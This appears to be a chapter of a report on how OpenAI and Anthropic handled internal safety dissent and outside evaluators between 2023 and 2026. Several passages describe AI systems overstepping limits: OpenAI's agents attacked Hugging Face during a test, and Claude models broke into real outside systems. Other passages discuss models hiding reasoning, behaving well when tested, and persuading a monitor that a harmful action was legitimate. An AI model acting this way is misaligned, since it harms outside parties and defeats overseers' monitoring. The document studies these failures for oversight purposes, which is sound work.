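1. On 7 August 2026 it announced that it could not rule out "Critical" hacking ability, the framework's highest level, in an unreleased model called Astra. It had reached this conclusion the night before, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).
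2. On 18 August it disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for its latest models intended for release. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold.
3. On 1 September it confirmed the "Critical" rating in OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the first time that it had rated a model so dangerous.
4. On 28 September, in OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, it proposed that labs should have to write structured safety documentation before continuing any such training run.

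OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports "great cost and delays" to the company's research. Monitoring now adds roughly 20% to the computing power used by the work it covers, a figure unrelated to the 20% once promised to Superalignment. If the monitoring system raises its most serious kind of alarm, the safety, security and research teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This new rule requires the people who want to continue to prove that it is safe to do so, whereas the engineers who opposed the Challenger launch had to prove that it would fail.

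The company gave something up by pausing, which makes the pause better evidence of vigilance than a new committee or job title. But the pause followed a public embarrassment, and NASA's history suggests that such vigilance is easiest to keep up in the first years after an accident. The company conceded that its earlier monitoring had not covered every training run in which models used tools.

OpenAI's conduct didn't quite match its own framework, either. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, pointed out that OpenAI had not yet specified its safeguards for "Critical" models. The framework required OpenAI to halt further development until it had specified them, but OpenAI let some of Astra's training continue under tighter security. It could reasonably argue that its new security rules were the missing safeguards. But it had expected to update the framework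 before any model became this capable, and it was still working on the new version after rating Astra "Critical". The company released Astra in November.

### Inside research or outside it

In July 2026 OpenAI merged its safety and research organisations. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving after two years in the post. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, whose new title was vice-president of research and safety. According to The Next Web, this was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research leader.

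Chen argued that integration gives safety staff "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches. A separate team often sees a model only when it is nearly finished, when changes are expensive and everybody is waiting for the release. The attack on Hugging Face strengthens his argument because it happened during testing, so safety staff who only approved releases at the end of the process would not have helped.

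Critics reply that a safety team inside a research division is less independent and has less power to delay or block a product. NASA's safety engineers at Marshall had the same problem.

The critics may overestimate the power of OpenAI's separate safety teams, none of which ever had a formal veto. The teams could delay a product only through personal standing, the threat of resignation, or access to the board. A merger can still weaken all three, because an objection now passes through a research executive before it reaches anyone who could act on it.

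The two sides are mostly talking about different jobs. One is helping to design the training, which is easier to do alongside the researchers. The other is deciding whether to block a release, which should fall to someone who does not report to the people who did the work. OpenAI could have both if Glaese's staff did the first job and the board's committee did the second with its own information. The training pause, which came within weeks of the merger, shows that a delay is at least possible under the new structure. Stronger evidence would be embedded staff stopping a launch that research leaders wanted, at a time when no accident was in the news.

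### Changes on the seven indicators

Between late 2023 and late 2026, OpenAI's internal challenge became weaker in some respects and stronger in others.

| Question | Change |
|---|---|
| Who appoints the challengers? | Still the executives, who no longer have to consult the board |
| Whom do they report to? | Weaker, since safety now sits under a research leader |
| What may they see? | Stronger for some outside evaluators |
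| How long do they have? | Shorter by 2025, on the available reports |
| Can they delay a decision? | Stronger for the board's committee and during training; unchanged for the advisory group |
| May they publish? | Still restricted |

Some of the evidence on access and publication comes from METR (2026), which evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. OpenAI let METR use a version without the usual guardrails and read the model's unedited reasoning. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what METR published. The remaining indicator is what happens to people who object. It depends heavily on why OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026, and the researchers and the company disagree about the reason.

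The safety teams became less independent in their everyday work, though capacity did not fall overall. More of the formal power to stop a release moved up to a few part-time directors, who rely on the staff for information.

### Success or a lost lead

| When | Safety structures | Business and competition |
|---|---|---|
| July to December 2023 | Superalignment, Preparedness and the first framework begin; the board loses to Altman | GPT-4 leads the field; ChatGPT has 100 million weekly users |
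| May to July 2024 | Superalignment closes; the board's safety committee begins; Mądry moves | Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus has briefly overtaken GPT-4 in a public ranking |
| September to October 2024 | Altman leaves the committee; Mission Alignment opens; AGI Readiness closes | Investors value OpenAI at $157 billion |
| April 2025 | The new framework plays down drills; press reports of shorter testing | Investors value OpenAI at $300 billion; many people think Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro is the best model |
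| December 2025 to February 2026 | OpenAI plans a risk council and hires a new head of Preparedness; Mission Alignment closes | Altman declares a "code red" over Google's progress |
| July to September 2026 | Safety merges with research; Preparedness splits up; OpenAI pauses training | Revenue runs above $40 billion a year; OpenAI prepares to sell shares to the public |

Measured by users, revenue or valuation, OpenAI's success came before every cut and every addition in the table. Its growing success can't by itself explain why the company expanded its safety work in some months and reduced it in others.

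Competition explains the changes of April 2025 better than complacency does. They came within weeks of Google taking the lead in many people's opinion, and the new framework refers directly to what rivals might do. OpenAI also warned that its models would soon be capable of creating a meaningful risk of severe harm, which complacent companies don't usually do. The release of the flattering GPT-4o update is closer to success-induced rigidity, because OpenAI set aside its testers' doubts on the strength of good results with users.

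Neither explanation fits the end of Superalignment especially well. One of its leaders had tried and failed to remove the chief executive, so he was unlikely to stay long. The planned share sale, which could value OpenAI at $1 trillion according to CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*, is another possible cause of the 2026 reorganisations. A company preparing for such a sale wants a simpler structure and has more to lose from a late product.

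OpenAI was comfortably ahead of its rivals only from the release of GPT-4 in March 2023 until early 2024. During that time it expanded its safety work, creating the Superalignment and Preparedness teams and publishing the first Preparedness Framework, which promised yearly drills. This is evidence against the idea that success alone makes companies neglect their critics. However, a year may be too short for complacency to set in, and governments were pressing the labs hard at the time. In July 2023, the month it announced Superalignment, OpenAI also made voluntary safety commitments to the White House.

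## OpenAI's dissenting employees and outside investigators

OpenAI's safety staff judge the risk of challenging a plan partly by what happened to colleagues who did. Since 2024, the company has withdrawn exit agreements that barred criticism and has invited outsiders to investigate its worst security failure. It has also dismissed the researcher who was the investigators' technical contact.

### Shares in exchange for silence

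In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or reveal that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused could lose vested equity, a stake in the company they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance, left without signing, although he expected this to cost him most of his family's wealth.

Altman said that he had not known about the threat to people's equity, that it embarrassed him, and that OpenAI had never carried it out. Vox then published company documents with similar terms and his signature. OpenAI told former employees it would not enforce the agreements. Altman later said the company had removed the clauses in May so that employees could "raise concerns", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models*.

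Like the planned share sale in 2023, these agreements gave employees a financial reason not to oppose the company's leaders. The equity a critic could lose was worth far more after ChatGPT, so the same clause became a stronger threat. Nobody can say how much criticism it prevented, because people who kept quiet left no record. It probably discouraged former employees from explaining why they had left more than it discouraged current staff from objecting in meetings.

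In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI labs, 11 of them from OpenAI, published an open letter claiming a right to warn the public about advanced AI. They asked labs to drop bans on criticism, create an anonymous channel to directors, regulators and an independent body, and support open debate. They also wanted labs to promise not to punish people who went public after other channels had failed. They argued that existing whistleblower laws gave them too little protection because many of the risks that worried them did not involve breaking the law. All four signers who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names, evidently because they thought signing was risky even after the company had withdrawn its exit agreements.

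### Dismissals with two explanations

OpenAI dismissed two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, in April 2024 for allegedly leaking information. Aschenbrenner, who had worked on the Superalignment team, said in a podcast interview that June that the supposed leak was a document of ideas about safety and security. He said he had checked it for sensitive material before sending it to three outside researchers for comment. He had earlier sent directors a memo criticising the company's security, and said OpenAI had given him a warning for it. OpenAI later said that the concerns he raised had not led to his dismissal. *OpenAI #8*, a commentary written soon after the interview, cautioned that this was only his side and that readers did not know what he had left out. Much less is public about Izmailov's case.

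In February 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed a senior safety executive who opposed its plan to allow erotic content on ChatGPT. OpenAI said she had discriminated against a male colleague because of his sex. She called the accusation "absolutely false", according to KFGO, a radio station that relayed the report. The same week, a researcher resigned over the company's plans for advertising in ChatGPT. Tom Cunningham, an economics researcher, had also left, accusing the company of silencing research. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*, OpenAI denied this and said it had expanded its economic research.

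A list of dismissed critics is weaker evidence of retaliation than it looks. Suppose 30% of a lab's safety staff have raised a serious objection in the past year, and the lab dismisses ten of them for unrelated reasons. If those ten are typical of the safety staff, on average three will have objected, and all three could plausibly claim they were punished for it. To find out whether OpenAI retaliates, investigators would need to compare the dismissal rates of employees who object and employees who don't, and OpenAI has published neither rate.

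### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face's systems during an internal cybersecurity evaluation. Three days after disclosing the attack, OpenAI promised a review with outside advisers, overseen by its board's Safety and Security Committee, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). The security firm CrowdStrike helped check the main findings, and the AI safety non-profits METR and Redwood Research assessed the models' behaviour, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.

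Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, did the METR and Redwood work. OpenAI at first planned for them to spend two days on its premises but invited them back twice, for a total of six days there. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports their findings and the terms they worked under.

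OpenAI set the period for them to study, from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the data came from the last week of it. The two sides agreed on seven questions. Six resembled questions that METR had already proposed for inquiries of this kind, and OpenAI added the seventh, about whether the test itself had encouraged the misbehaviour. The agreement excluded several other subjects:

- whether the attack was part of a wider pattern
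- how training had produced the behaviour
- how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked
- the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs

METR had said in late July what a full investigation would need, as The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarised. The investigators got only part of it:

| What METR wanted | What the investigators got |
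|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | They could run GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the research model behind about 95% of the agents |
| Complete records of the agents' work | About 1,300 transcripts, many with small gaps |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data | Outside the agreed scope |
| A judgement on whether the planned repairs would work | Outside the agreed scope |
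| Weeks or months | Six days on site |

METR had also said that a narrower inquiry could give the public basic facts sooner, and this one did. OpenAI told the investigators that its own researchers could not run the main model either.

The extra visits greatly improved the evidence. For the first two visits, the investigators worked from about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of intrusion. For the third, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts chosen by a simpler rule. The investigators then took a random sample of 100 messages between agents and tried to trace each one to its transcript. They concluded that the agents in their records had produced well over 95% of the relevant messages. OpenAI therefore could not have hidden much of the agents' communication by supplying only favorable transcripts.

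The investigators had too much material to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it. The model was made by OpenAI and was one of the two that had taken part in the attack. The investigators found errors in its work and could not rule out that it had misled them, although they noticed no specific lies. They took no payment from OpenAI, but it gave them free use of the model, worth roughly $400,000.

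OpenAI could redact anything that wasn't already public, but it agreed from the start to let the investigators describe the scope and terms of their work. They stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it in the report. One marked redaction concerns how the company trained and used the main research model. OpenAI also commented on the report's emphasis and tone, and the investigators made some changes in response. These terms gave the investigators more freedom than METR had in June, when it needed OpenAI's approval for its whole post about GPT-5.6 Sol.

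### An inquiry into models, not managers

Citing the New York Times, Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) wrote to Altman on 9 September that OpenAI had dictated the terms of the audit and limited it to one week of data. His criticism of the date limit is fair, and the investigators' own account supports it. But "dictated" is too strong a word for how the questions were set, since six of the seven were close to METR's own. OpenAI also extended the inquiry when the first data proved inadequate.

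His letter also showed why the narrow dates mattered. Other researchers had found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website, apparently written by OpenAI's agents over several weeks, and suggested that the company knew about them by June. An unnamed OpenAI employee had told Time that, internally, "related incidents have been happening for a while". If so, somebody at OpenAI may have seen a warning and done too little about it. OpenAI conceded in its own report that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

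The inquiry's seven questions covered what the AI agents did and why, but not whether any employee had raised the alarm or how managers had replied. The investigations of the Challenger accident and of Lehman Brothers are useful because they recovered exchanges of this kind. Blumenthal asked when the board's committee had learned of the breaches and whether OpenAI had rejected any of its recommendations. The answers would reveal more about challenges from inside OpenAI than anything in the August reports.

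METR defended the arrangement as "an excellent precedent" for independent investigation, Forlini reported. METR needs OpenAI's goodwill for its next visit, so its praise deserves somewhat less weight, though it also published a long list of the inquiry's limitations. The two August reports are better evidence of the arrangement's value. METR's report ran to 91 pages and OpenAI's to 37. *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem*, a critical commentary, points out that OpenAI's report contained almost none of the models' own reasoning, while METR's included it. Without the outside investigators, the public would have known much less about why the agents acted as they did.

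### A petition, a pause and a promise

A week after OpenAI disclosed the attack, employees of several labs published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a petition that eventually received 1,171 signatures. It warned that automated AI research might advance faster than people's ability to control the results, and that competition kept any single company from slowing down. The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing such research.

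OpenAI called its own training pause that August "pacing". Jasmine Wang, who helped lead the company's work on safety cases, coined the word, according to a letter she later wrote with two colleagues. OpenAI had evidently taken up some of its safety staff's ideas.

On 12 September, Altman promised independent evaluators continuing, "employee-like" access to OpenAI, just after Anthropic had made a similar pledge. Within a week, a letter backed by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton set out conditions that both labs would need to meet, as The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026) reported.

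### Three dismissals in October 2026

About three weeks after the promise, OpenAI dismissed Wang and two other safety researchers, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the inquiry. Balesni had also worked on the investigation and was negotiating with other companies about keeping models monitorable, meaning that people can follow and check their reasoning.

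The Wall Street Journal broke the news on 1 October. The next day, Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) relayed reports that some material might have gone to an outside AI safety organisation. A week later, the three researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, replied in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies. The table lists the accusations alongside their replies. Only the first accusation is OpenAI's official position. Those against Korbak and Wang are, by their account, what the company told them, and the others come from the letter's responses to rumours or to questions about the researchers' conduct.

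| Accusation | Reply | What outsiders have not seen |
|---|---|---|
| All three mishandled sensitive information | They followed the norms of the time, while OpenAI was still developing its policies for the inquiry | The policies, with dates |
| Korbak communicated wrongly with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and he tried to follow the policies that existed | His messages to METR |
| Balesni shared material outside the company | He kept his managers informed, believed senior leaders supported the work, and removed sensitive details | The material and any approvals |
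| Wang opened an executive's email | OpenAI had given her access for recruiting. She had asked for its removal, opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes | Her request to the IT staff and the access records |
| They leaked details of the Astra model's design to The Information | They did not, and the article undermined their own work | The source of the leak |
| They shared a memo meant for the board | OpenAI never raised this with them, and they believe it rests on a mistake | The memo and who received it |

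OpenAI announced on 9 October that a "thorough investigation" had found violations of "clear policies" on sensitive information (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). The company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). It told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but gave no details and did not link the dismissals to METR (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026).

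The letter does not deny that Korbak and Balesni shared information with outsiders, but it says they believed they had permission. Much of the dispute is therefore about what OpenAI's rules allowed. Both sides could be partly right if the company had a clear general rule about confidential material but no clear one about what to tell invited investigators. Aschenbrenner's case had depended on a similar question, since he too said he had removed sensitive material before consulting outsiders. Two and a half years later, the three researchers were still asking OpenAI to explain how its employees may work with outside investigators. Publishing the policy in force in August 2026 would settle part of the argument without revealing anything about the individuals.

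There is some reason to suspect retaliation. Two of the three had worked on an inquiry that embarrassed the company, and Korbak says OpenAI gave him its reason only orally before a security guard walked him out. Balesni wrote that he believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

But Wang's alleged offence did not involve outside evaluators. Nor was sharing the group's worry about monitorability enough to get someone dismissed, since OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had publicly expressed it too. The company might also have found other breaches while looking for the source of The Information's 1 September article on Astra. That would explain why such different accusations surfaced together, although no one has confirmed that this happened.

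### METR's access after the dismissals

Korbak and colleagues feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR or to restrict outside auditors much more tightly. The first has not happened. METR is one of the four groups in the pilot that OpenAI announced on 16 November, alongside Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

METR will search OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far for misbehaviour, including any that the company's monitors missed. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes terms that let METR sample saved versions of the model and records of its training, and set its own priorities within agreed limits. In August, questions about training were still out of scope. OpenAI has also provisionally agreed to let METR test its monitoring system again.

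The new access is still much more limited than an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that "nobody has access to internal Slack," the company's messaging system. She added that only two of the four groups seemed free to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such arrangements and that it expects to deepen its own. Lama Ahmad, its frontier assurances lead, said evaluators were getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models the company's researchers use.

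Apollo's terms are the clearest. It has a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months, and it will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Conversations with employees are more restricted:

1. OpenAI approves a list of employees who may talk to Apollo.
2. If anyone else makes contact, Apollo must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. It may also ask to speak to people who are not on the list.
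3. Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.
4. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

The second rule makes the programme much less useful to an employee with a private worry, who cannot approach Apollo without the company finding out. It does protect OpenAI against leaks, and the fourth rule gives readers some warning when the company has withheld confirmation. Mowshowitz thinks people should welcome the pilot, since nobody forced OpenAI to run it, but also say plainly that it does not meet Altman's September commitment.

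Some of the groups are also less independent than others. Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks it resembles ordinary contracting. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

### Fear and open disagreement

The evidence that the dismissals frightened people comes mostly from the people dismissed. Their letter says that communications about the dismissals made former colleagues afraid to speak, and Wang warned employees that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups "could be next". All three had friends at OpenAI and were well placed to hear of such fears, but they also had a strong interest in describing their dismissal as a threat to everyone.

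Their account is plausible even if OpenAI had good grounds for dismissing them. Suppose an employee thinks each message to an outside evaluator carries a 2% chance of breaking some unclear rule and costing her the job. If she sends 50 messages in a year, her chance of being fired is about 64%. It would be sensible for her to send far fewer, and she would hold back some that the company would have been happy for her to send. Clear rules would prevent most of this overcaution, and they would help OpenAI too.

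The *Pacing the Frontier* petition is weaker evidence of dissent at OpenAI than it first appears. According to the researchers' letter, 394 OpenAI employees signed it, about a third of all the signatures. But Pachocki also signed, and OpenAI's official account endorsed the idea of tools to control the pace of AI, as Huxiu's *OpenAI、Anthropic超1100名员工联名，要求AI刹车* (2026) reported from China, so employees who signed were publicly agreeing with their managers. Signing took more nerve at Meta, where the chief scientist signed although Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, published an attack on similar thinking the same day.

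The petition also came two months before the dismissals, so it cannot show whether people became more cautious afterwards. Evidence from September has the same limit. Blumenthal's letter cites a public post by Korbak, then still at OpenAI, to support its statement that Astra was "less monitorable" than earlier models. At that point an employee could apparently discuss an unflattering fact about a new product under his own name.

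OpenAI could measure a chilling effect much better than outsiders could. It could compare how many concerns safety staff raised, and how many of those staff worked with outside groups, in the three months before the dismissals and the three months after. If both numbers fell while the number of risky projects did not, the drop would be hard to explain except by fear. The Safety and Security Committee, one of the bodies the researchers addressed their letter to, has the standing to ask for those figures.

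Threat rigidity, which predicts tighter central control under threat, explains the October dismissals better than success does. OpenAI had huge revenue, but it was also dealing with an embarrassing attack, a leak about its newest model and questions from a senator. Inviting evaluators in seems to contradict this explanation, since a frightened company should want to keep them out. The approved lists and confirmation rules partly resolve the problem, because they kept close control over what employees could tell outsiders even as OpenAI let those outsiders see more of its models and training.

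## Anthropic's internal and outside reviews of its risk claims

In October 2025, Anthropic published a trial version of structured safety documentation for models its customers were already using. OpenAI proposed in September 2026 that labs write similar documentation before continuing some training runs. At Anthropic, one group of employees writes a report arguing that the company's models pose little risk. A second group of employees looks for weaknesses in the argument, and METR, an outside organization, also reviews it.

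### The October 2025 pilot

Samuel Bowman, Misha Wagner, Fabien Roger and Holden Karnofsky wrote the pilot report as practice. Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, would require such a report only after a model passed a capability threshold that none had yet reached, so no release depended on the result. The report mainly covered Claude Opus 4, and Anthropic was already selling newer models when it came out.

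The argument rested on three claims: that Opus 4 was unreliable at long, complicated tasks, that it could not dependably hide its reasoning while doing them, and that it probably had no dangerous goals that persisted from one conversation to the next. The authors then went through nine ways a model could do serious harm, such as poisoning the training data of its successors.

According to the *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR's team started work on 20 August and had about ten weeks. Anthropic gave it the unredacted report, the internal reviewers' draft and samples of test data. METR also sent the company a list of assumptions to confirm. It wanted to check the answers with employees who had not seen them, but interviewed only one before publishing. That employee's account matched the company's, which is weak reassurance. If one in five employees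 with relevant knowledge would have contradicted the company, a single interview had an 80% chance of missing the problem, compared with 11% for ten interviews.

METR's questions exposed one mistake. Anthropic had said that training put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. If training penalises a model for writing down suspicious thoughts, the model may learn to leave them out, which gives monitors less to read. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible and revised parts of the report. Bowman and colleagues say their work with the two review teams led to changes in Anthropic's training, meant to keep models' reasoning honest and easy to monitor. This is the clearest known case of a reviewer changing both Anthropic's report and its training.

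Reviewers had won the argument in 2025, but the problem remained, and the subject came up again in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, discusses it in *Anthropic Risk Report* under the heading "Exposing the Chain of Thought Reasoning To Grading Pressure Quite a Lot".

An early draft of METR's review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues, and the final version listed 3 and 9. The significant disagreements that remained were about how much Anthropic could infer from a model that looked well behaved:

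- Opus 4 might hide bad intentions out of habit, without ever writing them down.
- It might recognise a test and behave well for that reason, again without any visible reasoning.
- The report didn't explain how its authors had judged the difficulty of sabotaging safety research or poisoning training data.

METR still agreed that the risk was low, largely because Opus 4 wasn't capable enough to do much damage. Anthropic's authors did not accept every criticism and published with some disagreements unresolved.

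### The Alignment Stress-Testing team

The internal reviewers, Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger, belonged to the Alignment Stress-Testing team, a red team for Anthropic's own safety work. Hubinger set it up in early 2024 to look for ways the company's methods for making models behave, and its tests of whether they do, could fail. Like METR, the team endorsed the pilot report's overall rating but doubted some of the arguments for it.

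Neither Bowman and colleagues' summary nor METR's review names the team's manager. If that person also oversees the people who write the risk reports, the team is no more independent than NASA's safety engineers at Marshall were. Publication partly makes up for this. METR saw both the team's unredacted draft and the edited version, so it could have seen the change if a manager had pressed the team to soften a criticism during editing.

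In August 2026 Anthropic also had one of its own models, Claude Mythos 5, check whether its draft risk report misrepresented or left out anything the company knew. The model had access to internal Slack channels, documents and code. Its review took 24 minutes and opened with a conflict-of-interest statement, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. A review like this can cover far more material than a human team could read. But the model's approval is very weak evidence that the report is sound, because the report was partly about whether Claude models have hidden aims. Any specific omission it finds is much more useful, since a person can check it.

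### Four reviews that agreed on low risk

METR reviewed Anthropic's risk claims four times, counting the pilot, in the year after the pilot became public. Three reviews concerned misbehaving models, and the May 2026 review concerned the danger of AI automating research and development.

| Review | What METR used | Its view of the risk | Its main criticism |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Unredacted report, internal review, written answers, one formal interview | Low | Overconfident about hidden reasoning |
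| March 2026 | Unredacted report and other private material | Very low but not negligible | Several supporting claims weak without more analysis |
| May 2026 | Private material, some of it from an earlier review | Very low | Evidence inadequate to establish the conclusion |
| October 2026 | The internal version of the report alone | Low | Report inadequate for ruling out misalignment |

The ratings barely changed while the criticism grew harsher. METR's agreement came to depend on facts from outside the reports. In March, METR said it would have been less confident if Claude Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. In May, METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic if it had relied on the original report alone. Anthropic had drawn on a survey of its own staff, with a small sample and coarse questions, and had counted one missing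 answer as a "no". METR agreed because of its own testing and because nobody had reported the model automating any important field.

The October review was a fairly light one. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their detailed objections, which 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, set out for Japanese readers, include these:

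- The risk was low mainly because the models had limited abilities, and much less because of safeguards or training.
- Anthropic's methods might not have detected a higher risk if there had been one.
- A test of models' ability to act in secret was a poor guide to whether they could evade Anthropic's monitoring. It missed tricks such as persuading the monitor that a harmful action was legitimate, which a model later used in a real incident.
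- Examples that Anthropic had kept out of the public version suggested that its monitoring was weaker, and some forms of sabotage likelier, than outsiders would suppose.

The first objection matters most for the future, because a safety argument that depends on a model being too weak to cause harm no longer holds when the company trains a stronger one. The last objection is also a change from 2025, when METR judged the redactions reasonable.

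Anthropic was cautious in raising its own risk rating from "very low" to "low". It did so because it was less certain, although it thought its arguments probably still supported "very low". This suggests the company was still listening.

METR advised Anthropic in October 2025 to put more effort into finding and recording incidents, because a report of no known incidents is convincing only if someone has looked for them. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into real outside systems three times during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a faulty setup had connected them to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how staff missed a fourth case when they first searched about 141,000 transcripts. They found it in August while compiling transcripts for METR.

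The fourth incident happened in January, during testing of an early version of Opus 4.6. Anthropic had not yet noticed it in March, when METR took some comfort from that model's clean record. METR's statement was not wrong, because it was about public use, but the clean record was weaker evidence than it seemed. Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. In this case, outside review helped even before the reviewers started reading, because someone had to gather the files for them.

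### The Responsible Scaling Policy and the promise to stop

Any power these reviews have to stop a model comes from the Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic has rewritten several times.

The first version, from September 2023, committed the company to pause training or delay a release whenever its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. It even undertook to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. The October 2024 version put more detail into the arrangements for internal challenge:

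- Employees could report possible breaches anonymously to a Responsible Scaling Officer, with a route to the board if the report concerned the officer.
- Anthropic would protect them from retaliation, and would not use non-disparagement agreements to stop people raising safety concerns.
- Internal teams would comment on the company's reports about capabilities and safeguards, but the chief executive and the officer would decide.
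- Staff would rehearse emergencies, including a pause in training.
- An outside party would check about once a year whether the company had followed its own procedures.

Most of this is stronger than anything in OpenAI's framework of the time, but there is little public evidence of how it works in practice. Anthropic told METR in 2025 that it had received no reports of non-compliance related to sabotage. This may be because staff saw no breaches, or because they preferred to raise them with a colleague. In its reply to the Future of Life Institute about rehearsals, Anthropic cited only policy documents, which suggests it had no recent drill to describe.

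In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the promise to stop regardless of what its rivals did. It argued that if a careful developer pauses while others carry on, the least careful ones set the pace, and the world may end up less safe. It kept a narrower promise to delay dangerous work if it had a significant lead. In return it promised regular risk reports, with outside review in some cases.

Anthropic's argument is serious and much the same as OpenAI's case for its clause about rivals. But the narrower commitment has an obvious weakness. It depends on Anthropic having a significant lead, so it is least likely to apply in a close race, when the pressure to cut corners is greatest. Anthropic also judges for itself whether it has such a lead.

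The policy changed again before the August report. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists new thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons, along with changes to redactions and to how risk reports are governed and reviewed. A useful record would date each threshold change and show how close the company was to the threshold at the time. A company may have good technical reasons to revise a threshold, but Lehman Brothers also had reasons each time it raised its risk limit.

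### A warning threshold and the missing evidence

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe. But it thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

The public and private versions of the August report gave different impressions of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. In the public version, the company wrote that the speed-up was significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the company's central estimate in the private version was just below 2, and that the company thought this was more likely too high than too low but considered a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's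 own indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public wording was consistent with the company's best estimate but obscured how close that estimate was to 2.

METR made its own estimate after eleven weeks of access to Anthropic's internal data and researchers. Most of the team concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic's models were improving at clearly defined tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a multiple of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

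Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder who serves as Responsible Scaling Officer, conceded that this made METR's work harder to check. This is a better reason than ordinary commercial secrecy, because publishing ways to speed up AI research could itself increase the danger. But the removals still leave readers relying on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal", in METR's words. By contrast, in its pilot assessment of four labs early in 2026, METR reported that none of them had removed anything important to its conclusions beyond what the report noted. The pilot concerned AI agents escaping control, a subject with fewer trade secrets, so the difference doesn't prove that Anthropic had become more secretive.

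### Six outsiders with staff passes

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised in September 2026 to give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to that of employees. The following month, six people from METR received company hardware, desks and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk-assessment team. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explained that the company could not publish everything relevant to safety, so it wanted outsiders to see the evidence and publish reasoned conclusions.

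The terms, as 春夏冬 describes them, give METR more freedom than it had before:

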